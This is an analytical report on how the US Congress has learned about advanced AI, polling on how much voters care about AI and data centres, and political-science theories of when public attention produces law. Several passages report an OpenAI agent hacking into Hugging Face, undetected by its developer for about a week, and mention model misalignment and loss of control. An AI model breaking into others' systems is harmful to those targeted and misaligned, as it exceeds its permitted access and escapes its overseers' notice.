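The House organised later than the Senate but produced a more detailed report. In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed a task force of 12 members from each party. Its chairman, Jay Obernolte, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and its co-chairman, Ted Lieu, has a degree in computer science. In December 2024 the task force published a report of more than 250 pages, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The task force favoured moving in small steps and letting existing agencies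 handle AI in their own fields.

That report came out 17 days before the Congress ended, too late for members to turn it into law in the same session. The members who wrote it may have gained more from it than those who read it. Obernolte and Lieu were among the ten House members of both parties who urged their leaders in September 2026 to pass AI safety legislation.

### Whether to learn in private

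There is a reasonable case for closed briefings. A legislator can ask a basic question without an opponent turning it into a campaign ad. Companies can describe security flaws that would be dangerous to publish, and might show legislators evidence like the material that Anthropic had METR redact from its November report. Intelligence agencies can discuss some subjects only in private.

Lawmakers spoke frankly about AI at a low-key gathering with experts and executives in April 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to Carrier Management (2026). According to an account on the website of Rep. Min's office, one speaker said he did not think AI was going to kill us. Another speaker, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, warned that the country could lose its lead on AI if Congress ignored national security.

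But embarrassment evidently deters members less than it might have in 2023, because they have asked very similar questions on camera. At a June 2025 House hearing meant to be about competition with China, Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a rogue AI army, as *Congress Asks Better Questions* recounts. Jill Tokuda asked whether loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that everyone would have to contend with. Her colleague Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

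The Insight Forums also made poor use of meeting in private. At the first one, Schumer moderated while most senators listened, and Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that senators could not question the executives. Closed sessions seem easiest to defend when the material really is confidential and public hearings continue alongside them.

### Segerie's levels of belief

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risks. Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, argues that most of the people who make AI policy do not believe there is a catastrophic risk, largely because nobody has ever had a serious conversation with them about it. (He uses this to argue for more advocacy, a case that a later section takes up.) He describes belief as a series of levels:

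- **Level 0:** the policymaker knows that serious people think there is a big problem.
- **Level 1:** the policymaker is convinced that AI threatens humanity's survival.
- **Level 2:** the policymaker actively pushes for measures against that threat.
- **Level 3:** the policymaker keeps pushing even alone, or at some cost.

Only Level 3 amounts to political will. Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums are below even Level 0.

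He thinks the US Congress is somewhat further along. Around the start of July 2026, he counted 40 current members who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, about 7% of Congress, and put them at Level 0 or 1. The count was up from "a handful" in early 2023, and he puts the doubling time at roughly 5.5 months. He places about three members at Level 3: Hawley and Blumenthal, who introduced a bill to make companies test frontier models for loss-of-control risks before deployment, and Bernie Sanders.

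As an illustration, if the doubling continued, going from 40 members to half of Congress (268) would take about 2.7 doublings, or 15 months. That would be around October 2027. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive at about the same time.

Segerie's figures are not quite consistent. If the number of members doubled every 5.5 months, 40 in mid-2026 would imply less than one in early 2023, about 41 months earlier. If the "handful" in early 2023 was five people, the number has since doubled three times, or about once every 14 months. At that rate, reaching half of Congress would take about three more years, and the Congress elected in 2026 will have ended by then. The 5.5-month figure may describe only a recent burst. Segerie wishes the trend were as solid as METR's measurements of AI capabilities.

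Even a well-measured trend might not continue. The first 40 members were presumably the most interested, and the next 200 will be harder to reach. Elections also replace some members, although several newly elected ones have written state AI laws. Party loyalty is another obstacle. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found that views on AI now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans wanting a hands-off approach. In September 2026 President Trump called the fears about AI a "hoax", so a Republican who voices them contradicts the party's leader. But incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which happened after Segerie's count, could speed up the trend.

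### Talking about a risk and understanding it

A second count shows that public statements only loosely track concern about safety. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong user had one AI model collect every member of Congress's statements on AI and another score them. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, and the search found no substantial statements from 151. Of the 21 members named in the post, seven worry only or mainly about losing an AI race to China. These seven are as aware of AGI as the other 14, but their worry might well lead them to want companies to go faster.

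One commenter on these two posts, who had recently started working in politics, warned that some of the politicians who explain an issue best are also the most captured by special interests, and that a member can express concern about an issue and still vote against every bill that addresses it. Another suggested replacing Segerie's levels with eight finer ones that distinguish between agreeing privately, making public statements, and taking a first step. Segerie accepted the change.

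Neither version measures knowledge. A senator who studied the evidence for months and concluded that the risk was small would be at Level 0, but might write a much better testing rule than a senator at Level 1 who believed everything in a frightening video.

Legislators' knowledge may also depend on whether they use AI. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 will probably underestimate current models, although using one doesn't teach anyone how to prevent loss of control. In early 2026, the consultancy Penta surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and "key opinion formers", and 51% put AI among the three areas most in need of more federal regulation. Cryptocurrency came second, at 34%. But the same research, described in Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), found that Democrats, who generally want more regulation, were more than twice as likely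 as Republicans to avoid AI entirely.

### Who gets the meeting

Some advocates brief legislators one at a time. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, asks them for binding rules on superintelligence and talks openly about extinction. Gabriel Alfour, who helps lead this work, writes in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them have supported its campaign. He says experts had wrongly warned that politicians would not be receptive to such arguments. According to Segerie, a single ControlAI employee in Canada assembled a cross-party group of MPs who signed the campaign's statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

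A success rate of up to three in four is high, but politicians who accept such a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who decline it, and signing a statement is easy. Even if all 112 sit at Westminster, they make up less than a tenth of the members of its two chambers.

Segerie's evidence on persuasion is much less encouraging. He cites a study of doorstep conversations by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which ten minutes of talk moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He expects "almost nothing" from a half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff, so he recommends repeated contact from several independent people. The two accounts may be compatible, because Alfour thinks most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or extinction risk, and giving someone a first opinion should be easier than changing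 an old one.

AI companies can afford frequent contact with policymakers. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry (ten of them with Google), 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. These figures, which Segerie quotes, come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. In 2025 the group counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists working on the EU's digital laws, more than one for each of the 720 members of the European Parliament.

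EU negotiators settled most of the AI Act in 2023, so the imbalance in that year's meetings matters. Some imbalance is unavoidable, since officials who want to know how a model works have to ask the people who built it. Companies' interests also vary, and a small company that buys AI wants different rules from one that sells it. The number of meetings doesn't measure what anyone came away believing, and the EU later adopted its chapter on general-purpose models. Still, an official who has seven meetings with industry for every one with civil society will hear companies' objections to a rule far more often than the reasons for it.

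### Asking for incidents within 48 hours

Companies decide much of what Congress learns about their failures. Obernolte, Lieu and eight colleagues wrote in a letter signed in September that OpenAI did not know for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They also wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern".

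On October 29, 2026, the senior Democrats on the House committees that deal with AI asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. These would include cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Frank Pallone of the Energy and Commerce Committee announced the request in a release carried by Targeted News Service. According to National Law Review (2026), the 48 hours start when a company detects the incident. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, which took about a week to detect, Congress would hear about nine days after the attack.

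The companies had no legal duty to comply, and Democrats, who were in the minority, could not force them to answer. In August, Democrats had already asked Johnson, in another letter from Rep. Casar's office, to schedule open hearings with the chief executives. State laws on frontier AI require incident reports too, but these go to state officials.

Democrats will control the committees from January 3, 2027, and will be able to issue subpoenas, which compel people to testify or hand over documents. In National Law Review, lawyers advise companies to prepare executives for testimony now and to review which documents they keep and which are legally privileged. Members can therefore expect careful answers. They may also find that a company does not know why its model misbehaved. In Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser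 of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, said that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

Members will also have to find time to learn about advanced AI. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a list of the technology investigations that lawmakers say they want. On December 1, none of the top ten entries was about the safety of frontier models. Eight concerned the chipmaker Nvidia and its chief executive, one concerned Google's dealings with schools, and one concerned the government's surveillance contractors.

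## What voters think of AI and how high they rank it

Members of Congress tend to make time for issues their voters bring up, but few voters bring up AI unless they are asked about it. In 2026, about two in three Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast. But when Pew Research Center asked people to name an issue in their own words, about one in 50 named AI or technology. People can worry about AI and still vote based on another issue, such as rent.

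### When the pollster brings up AI

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Pew had asked a similar question from February 17 to 23, but also let people answer "not sure". In that poll, 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure" (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). About the same share thought AI was moving too fast with or without the extra option. The polls were eight months apart, so wording may not explain every difference between their results. YouGov (2026) got 71% with a similar question in May.

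Long before AI became an election issue, most people said they were concerned about it when pollsters asked. In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT came out, YouGov polled 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 62% were somewhat or mostly concerned about AI and that 72% preferred to slow its development. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of 1,001 registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025. That was up only seven points from two years earlier, although AI had improved enormously. Polls of this kind alone would have given politicians little warning that AI would become an issue in the 2026 campaign.

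These questions also make it easy to sound worried, because someone can be very concerned about every issue at once. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,554 US adults from July 6 to 12. About half of the respondents rated their concern about "the role of artificial intelligence (AI) in the economy", and 49% of them were very concerned. Fewer were very concerned about people being unable to find work (44%), but more were about the price of food and consumer goods (66%) and the cost of healthcare (69%).

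The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from February 17 to March 20, 2026, and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Voters don't clearly favour either party on AI policy. In Pew's July survey, 51% agreed with neither party on it, the highest share for any of the 12 policy areas covered, while 23% agreed with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats. Worry about AI may be becoming more partisan. Around the start of June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, the AP-NORC figures were about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. President Trump called fears about AI a hoax between the two polls, which could explain some of the change, but two polls by different organisations can't establish that.

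### Rating issues one at a time

Polls measure salience better when they ask about AI alongside other issues. In October 2026, Pew Research Center asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). AI ranked 11th, with 44% calling it very important, compared with 84% for the economy. Similar shares said the same of abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%). Supporters of Democratic candidates were more likely to call AI very important (54%) than supporters of Republican candidates (34%).

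Voters in this survey could rate every issue very important. The 16 percentages add up to 823%, so the average voter gave that rating to about eight issues. It helps an issue to be one of those eight, but a candidate can't campaign on all of them, and a new Congress can't start with all of them.

In an October AP-NORC poll, around four in ten registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. About eight in ten said the same of lowering the cost of living, and about seven in ten of ending the war with Iran. In the AP-NORC poll on AI itself, about eight in ten adults had said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The two questions went to slightly different groups, but the main difference is probably that the October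 question asked about AI alongside the cost of living and the war.

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, ranked 39 issues in a survey of 8,559 people from online panels on January 22–25, 2026. AI came 29th, but it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue (Blue Rose Research, 2026). It ranked ahead of guns, climate change, abortion and gas prices, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

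The comparison with gas prices probably did not hold for long. The United States went to war with Iran soon afterwards, and Pew found that the share of adults who were very concerned about gasoline prices rose from 34% in January to 56% in July. An issue can fall in a ranking because people become more concerned about something else, even if their views on the issue itself stay the same.

Blue Rose's other questions deserve more suspicion than its ranking. One asked people to choose between government help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies to keep innovating, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Nearly 60% chose help for workers, which is not surprising because the wording of the other option included an argument against it. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises another part of the survey, which tested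 a political ad claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, also complains that Blue Rose led with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and gave little prominence to the almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future. Both results can be accurate, since one concerns a technology that does not exist yet, but readers get a very different impression depending on which comes first.

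### Asking for one issue

Pew's July survey included an experiment on wording. It asked all respondents which one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Half the sample (1,793 people) answered in their own words, and the other half (1,761) chose from five issues or wrote in another. The table shows both results alongside the October ratings.

| Issue | Own words, July | From a list, July | Very important, October |
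|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 27% | 47% | 84% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% | 59% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% | 68% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% | 57% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | Not on the list | 44% (AI only) |
| Education | 1% | 5% | 62% |

(The July columns cover all adults and the October column covers registered voters.)

Listing healthcare as an option made people nearly five times as likely to choose it. AI was not on the list, which made people unlikely to name it, and so few wrote it in that Pew did not report it separately. A journalist who saw only the second column might wrongly conclude that nobody wanted to hear about AI.

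The 2% in the first column includes people who named some other technology, so the figure for AI alone may be lower. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 1% and 3%. Another 27% gave no answer or did not know, which suggests that many people had no issue in mind.

However, even fewer respondents (1%) named education on the same question, yet three months later 62% of registered voters rated it very important to their vote. The open question measures what comes to mind first, and in 2026 concern about prices left little room for other issues. AI's 2% share therefore suggests that it is a poor issue for a candidate to open with, but it doesn't show that voters are indifferent to it.

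Other polls that ask for a single issue give similar results. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters on February 17–19 to name the most important political issue in a few words. The results have separate categories for climate (1%) and Jeffrey Epstein (2%) but none for AI, so any mentions of AI must have been in the 6% for "other". In October an NBC News poll found that 3% of voters considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that even 3% is a big change from 2024, when practically nobody would have named data centres.

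Congressional staff also expected AI to rank low among voters' concerns. In spring 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to Americans as they decided how to vote in November. Only 6% included AI or data centres (7% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans), while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. These figures measure staff's estimates rather than voters' own views, though the single-issue questions suggest that the 94% of staff who left AI out were right. But an aide who believes that AI won't matter in the election has less reason to spend time learning about it.

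### The exit poll

AI suddenly looked much more important in the exit poll for the November 3 election. The polling company SSRS ran the poll for several news organisations, which each published their own account of the results. In 2025, its clients were ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and the Associated Press (SSRS, 2025). Interviewers spoke to voters at polling places on election day and in the weeks before.

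The widely quoted figure of 56% comes from NBC News. It combines the 23% of voters who said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress with the 33% who called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Nazzaro and Frazin, Reason and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) all describe the question as one about data centres, though some reports, including The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, apply the 56% more broadly to "AI and data centers". The 56% would include someone angry about a building site near their house, but might not include someone afraid of losing control of AI.

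Data centres were a major factor for 56% of voters but the top issue for 3%, mostly because voters could name as many factors as they liked. About nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026) gives a figure of 74% for the war with Iran. These figures and the 56% for data centres add up to about 310%, so the average voter called about three of these four issues a crucial or major factor.

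Asked by the exit poll to pick their most important issue from a list, the same voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports the same pattern in the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, most of whom named one of those two issues. If NBC's October poll and the exit poll describe roughly the same electorate, only about one in 19 of the voters who counted data centres as a big factor would have picked them as the most important issue.

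The single-issue figure may be a little too low, because voters' concerns overlap. Reason argues that people dislike data centres mainly because they fear higher electricity prices, so some of those who put the cost of living first had data centres partly in mind. That is plausible, but Pew's figures suggest the effect was modest. The share of adults very concerned about the price of electricity rose only from 51% to 54% between January and July, while concern about gasoline prices rose by 22 points.

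The 56% is probably too high as a measure of what drove people's votes. Many people will agree that something mattered to them once an interviewer has mentioned it, and a loyal Democrat who dislikes data centres can call them a major factor despite being certain to vote Democratic anyway. Election returns are better evidence than polls of whether data centres changed any results. The 23% who said "crucial" is a more informative measure of salience than the 56%, although those voters could call several other issues crucial too.

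### What people are worried about

"Concern about AI" covers worries that call for quite different laws. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October 2026 asked separately about several risks. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, these shares of Americans saw a high risk of each outcome:

- AI hacking into secure computer systems: 73%
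- AI eliminating many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%
- more economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

Hacking ranked first in a year when an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face. Job losses were already a common fear in August 2025, when Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,446 US adults. The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows* reports that 71% thought AI could permanently put too many people out of work, 77% feared that people would use it to cause political chaos, and 61% worried about the electricity it needs.

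In this polling, children come up mostly in interviews. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher who uses AI to prepare assignments, told the Associated Press that she was deeply concerned about its effects on children. The closest figure in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is the two-thirds of respondents who feared that AI companions might replace human relationships, though that question concerned people of all ages.

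Opinion on loss of control is the most sensitive to wording. In the 2023 YouGov poll, about three in four Democrats and Republicans believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In October 2026, 33% of people said there was a "high risk" of extinction, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans. The lower figure doesn't mean that fear had halved, because the 2023 question was only about whether the threat was possible. Meanwhile, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make sure that AI stays under human control. These answers are consistent if people want control as a precaution against something they think is unlikely.

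The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* found that voters leaned towards economic disruption when asked whether that or AI escaping human control worried them more. Most voters might therefore not mind if a candidate talked about AI without ever mentioning loss of control.

Voters hold some of their clearest opinions on data centres. In the exit poll, 76% of voters opposed building one in their community. In Pew's October survey, 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby and only 8% liked them. Even among Republican candidates' supporters, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them, though almost as many had no feeling either way as disliked them.

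It is less clear how far this opposition is about AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear that AI will replace them. CBS News finds that the people who think AI does more harm than good are also the people who oppose local data centres. But its polling earlier in the year linked the opposition to the environment and local resources. In the ABC poll, more people opposed new data centres (about two-thirds) than thought AI was bad for society (57%), so at least some opponents don't think AI is bad for society. A legislator could satisfy them with a rule on electricity bills or planning permission without doing anything about the testing of frontier models.

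Pollsters have asked much less about when the public expects human-level AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked US adults whether superhuman AI would be developed, and a majority thought it would. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that it is safe. These answers don't show when people expect superhuman AI. The closest evidence on timing is Todd's scoring of past forecasts, in which the general public was among the groups that most underestimated AI progress. So many people who say AI is moving too fast may still underestimate how fast it will move.

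### A seven-country experiment

Most of these polls let people ask for safety without giving anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made respondents weigh trade-offs in a conjoint experiment. Respondents compare whole packages whose features vary at random, and researchers use many such choices to work out how much each feature matters.

The survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults in December 2025, at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It used quotas to match each country's population by age, gender and education. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, picking the one they preferred and rating both from 1 to 7. Each proposal aimed at innovation or safety, put government or companies in charge, and worked nationally or internationally. Respondents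 did this for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a balanced description of the benefits and risks in each.

Lundgren and Tallberg then calculated how often people chose the proposals that aimed at safety, whatever their other features, an average called a marginal mean. Because the features vary at random, differences in who runs the scheme, or at what level, should roughly cancel out. People chose safety proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred schemes run by government to those run by companies, and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were only about a quarter as large.

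A 12-point gap looks small compared with the result of a Fox News poll from the same month, in which eight in ten US voters chose careful development of AI over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The method explains part of the difference, because respondents in the experiment were also weighing two other features, and the aim could not affect their choice when both proposals in a pair had the same one. Still, 80% support for caution in a simple poll may shrink when caution is part of a package, as it is in any real bill.

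The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred to have government in charge, while Brazilians slightly preferred companies. The preference for international rules did not extend to the two leading AI powers. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

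The experiment is good evidence about which kind of AI rules people want, and it found no sign that left-right ideology affects this preference. It can't show how much people want those rules, because respondents never had to choose between a law on AI and another priority, such as cheaper healthcare. Respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else, which matters because legislators also tend to be well educated and well paid.

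## When public attention leads to law and when it does not

Legislatures often fail to pass laws that most people want, even when the public is paying attention. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people, most of them young children, at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities* (Grossmann, 2014) reports that media interest in gun control lasted much longer than after other shootings. The proposed laws had overwhelming public support, but little came of the proposals. In contrast, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although even a year later few Americans brought up AI unless a pollster mentioned it.

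Four accounts from political science help to explain how intense attention can produce no law while much weaker attention stops one.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The idea of a policy window comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers about US health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described policymaking as three streams, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis list as problems, policies and politics. Officials notice problems, and specialists work on proposals, often for years. Elections and changes in the national mood affect what politicians are willing to do. The streams mostly run separately, and a policy window is a brief chance to join them.

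Specialists may need to have a solution ready before policymakers become interested in the problem. Attention often shifts before anyone can work out the options from scratch, so most opportunities to change policy pass unused (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

Kingdon's account implies that a surge of public interest in AI will be mostly wasted unless a workable bill already exists. Illinois could act quickly because it had one, borrowed largely from California and New York. But the account is easy to fit to any outcome afterwards, because anyone can explain a bill's passage by an open policy window and its failure by a missing stream. It can be used to predict an outcome only if someone says beforehand which stream is missing.

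### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, doubted that Americans would stay interested in any domestic problem for long. The essay, which *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length, describes five stages:

1. A problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public ignores it.
2. Something dramatic alarms the public, which is also confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly.
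3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional revivals of interest.

Institutions that governments create while people are alarmed usually outlast the alarm. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the War on Poverty and still existed in 1972. (President Nixon began dismantling it the following year, though some programmes that it started, such as Head Start, still exist.)

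*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes, usually during or just after the peak in public concern. In five areas, including defence and welfare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This is a rough measure, because a government can reorganise an office without changing what it does. Still, the result supports Downs's point that an issue rarely becomes as neglected again as it was at first.

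Downs thought three traits made an issue likely to go through the cycle: only a minority suffers from the problem, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its cause, and the problem has stopped being exciting. AI had the first two in 2023, when few people had suffered much from it and millions enjoyed using it. The third fits AI badly, because companies keep releasing more capable models, which keep causing new incidents. Interest in AI grew during 2025, whereas someone applying the cycle mechanically at the end of 2024 would have expected it to fade.

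### Baumgartner and Jones on sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they leave thousands of others to small communities of specialists, lobbyists and agency staff. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues call a community dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly. Outsiders leave it alone as long as they accept its "image" of the issue. Nuclear power had a policy monopoly while Americans associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents drew attention to danger and environmental damage.

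Once outsiders become interested, small changes can reinforce one another. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. It also appears in the federal budget. Across 60 spending categories from 1947 to 2003, most yearly changes were tiny and a few were huge, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would have.

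According to this theory, AI law would change little for years and then change by more than most people expected. But Baumgartner and colleagues say the theory cannot predict when a large change will happen on any particular issue. They also say that reaching the national agenda is necessary for a major change but does not guarantee one. The theory is therefore of limited use for judging whether a law will pass before transformative AI arrives.

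Campaigners who fail in one place can try another. According to Baumgartner and Jones, large national changes in welfare and tobacco policy grew out of decisions by individual states that other states then copied. Other states have already used California's AI law as a model, although copying among states falls far short of a federal law.

### Culpepper's quiet politics

Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, argues that business loses influence over the rules on an issue as the public comes to care about it. Most of Culpepper's evidence concerns the rules on buying and selling companies in Europe and Japan, which matter a lot to managers but very little to most voters. *Quiet politics* (2011), a blog post about the book, quotes the book's explanation that managers win in such cases because they lobby well and because legislators and reporters defer to their expertise.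 House Speaker Mike Johnson showed this deference when he said Congress was less qualified than AI developers to write the rules.

If Culpepper is right, AI companies should have the most influence over details that bore voters and at stages that reporters rarely cover. New York's RAISE Act fits this prediction fairly well, since negotiators weakened it after the legislature passed it, while it awaited the governor's signature.

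*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) revisits the theory after a decade of populism. Voters who distrust elites are less impressed by business expertise. Companies also increasingly act alone instead of through their associations, which lets governments play them off against one another. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, supported the Illinois AI bill, while the trade group TechNet objected to it. But attention restrains business only if voters get roughly the same news, and Culpepper worries that partisan outlets now often cover different stories altogether.

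### Whether opinion moves policy

All this matters only if public opinion affects policy. In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the studies in major journals and found that opinion had affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases researchers had checked. The effect was stronger on salient issues and remained strong when researchers accounted for interest groups, parties and elites. Burstein cautioned against generalising too far. Pollsters mostly ask about prominent issues, so researchers know much less about obscure ones, where opinion probably matters least.

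Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a much bleaker conclusion in 2014. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific policy change, and checked whether the government made that change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with median incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile, their stand-in for economic elites. They also measured interest groups' positions. Bashir (2015) reprints the main results, in which a coefficient near zero means a group's views made practically no difference.

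| Group | Coefficient when considered alone | Coefficient with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Median-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In Gilens and Page's model, ordinary people's opinions have almost no effect on policy once the rich and interest groups are included. They concluded that average citizens get the policies they want mainly when the rich want them too. If so, public attention to AI would achieve little unless wealthy people shared the public's concern, and in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment high earners put less weight on safety.

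Bashir's reply is mainly statistical. The two income groups usually agreed, and the correlation between their preferences was 0.94 in the raw data and 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. When two possible causes are so closely related, a regression can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Bashir tested this by generating artificial data with the same correlations, setting the "true" influence of median-income citizens, and checking whether the method recovered it. With a true coefficient of 0.4, more than half that of the elites, the estimate was practically zero in over 20% of trials. The published result was only about 2.5 times as likely under a true value of 0.03, or almost no influence, as under 0.41, or about half as much influence as the rich.

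Bashir also found that when the two groups disagreed, each got its way about equally often. The whole model explains less than 10% of the variation in what the government did, so other causes may matter a lot.

Nobody in this dispute denies that majorities have trouble changing policy. The government made 47% of the changes that at least 80% of median-income citizens favoured, and 52% of those that at least 80% of elites favoured. It made 33% of all the proposed changes in the data, so even overwhelming support from median-income citizens improved a proposal's chances by only about 14 percentage points.

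Grossmann questions whether attention itself leads to policy change. He collected 790 significant domestic policy changes from 268 histories of American policy since 1945. The government was no more likely to change policy on an issue when the public considered it the country's most important problem, or when the media covered it more. For half of the changes, no historian credited public opinion, elections, media coverage or events. In most accounts, insiders reached a compromise, sometimes on subjects few people were following, such as student loan reform in 2010.

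Congressional hearings follow public priorities. *Who Leads?* reports a strong correlation between changes in what people call the most important problem and changes in the share of hearings on issues such as the economy, health and the environment. But a committee chair can schedule a hearing, whereas a law needs majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature. Voters who want Congress to pay attention to AI can therefore get hearings without getting new rules.

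Burstein and Grossmann disagree less than they seem to. Burstein's review is about whether policy follows what the public wants, and Grossmann's study is about whether the government acts at all. Both could be right if attention mainly affects who wins when the government acts and has little effect on how often it acts. That is close to Culpepper's view.

### The attention that followed ChatGPT

ChatGPT made AI a prominent political issue in 2023 and 2024. Congress held public hearings, and the Senate held closed Insight Forums. But the most important binding federal measure on frontier AI was an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers to tell the government about very large training runs. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Congress passed no law on frontier AI, and Governor Newsom vetoed California's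 SB 1047.

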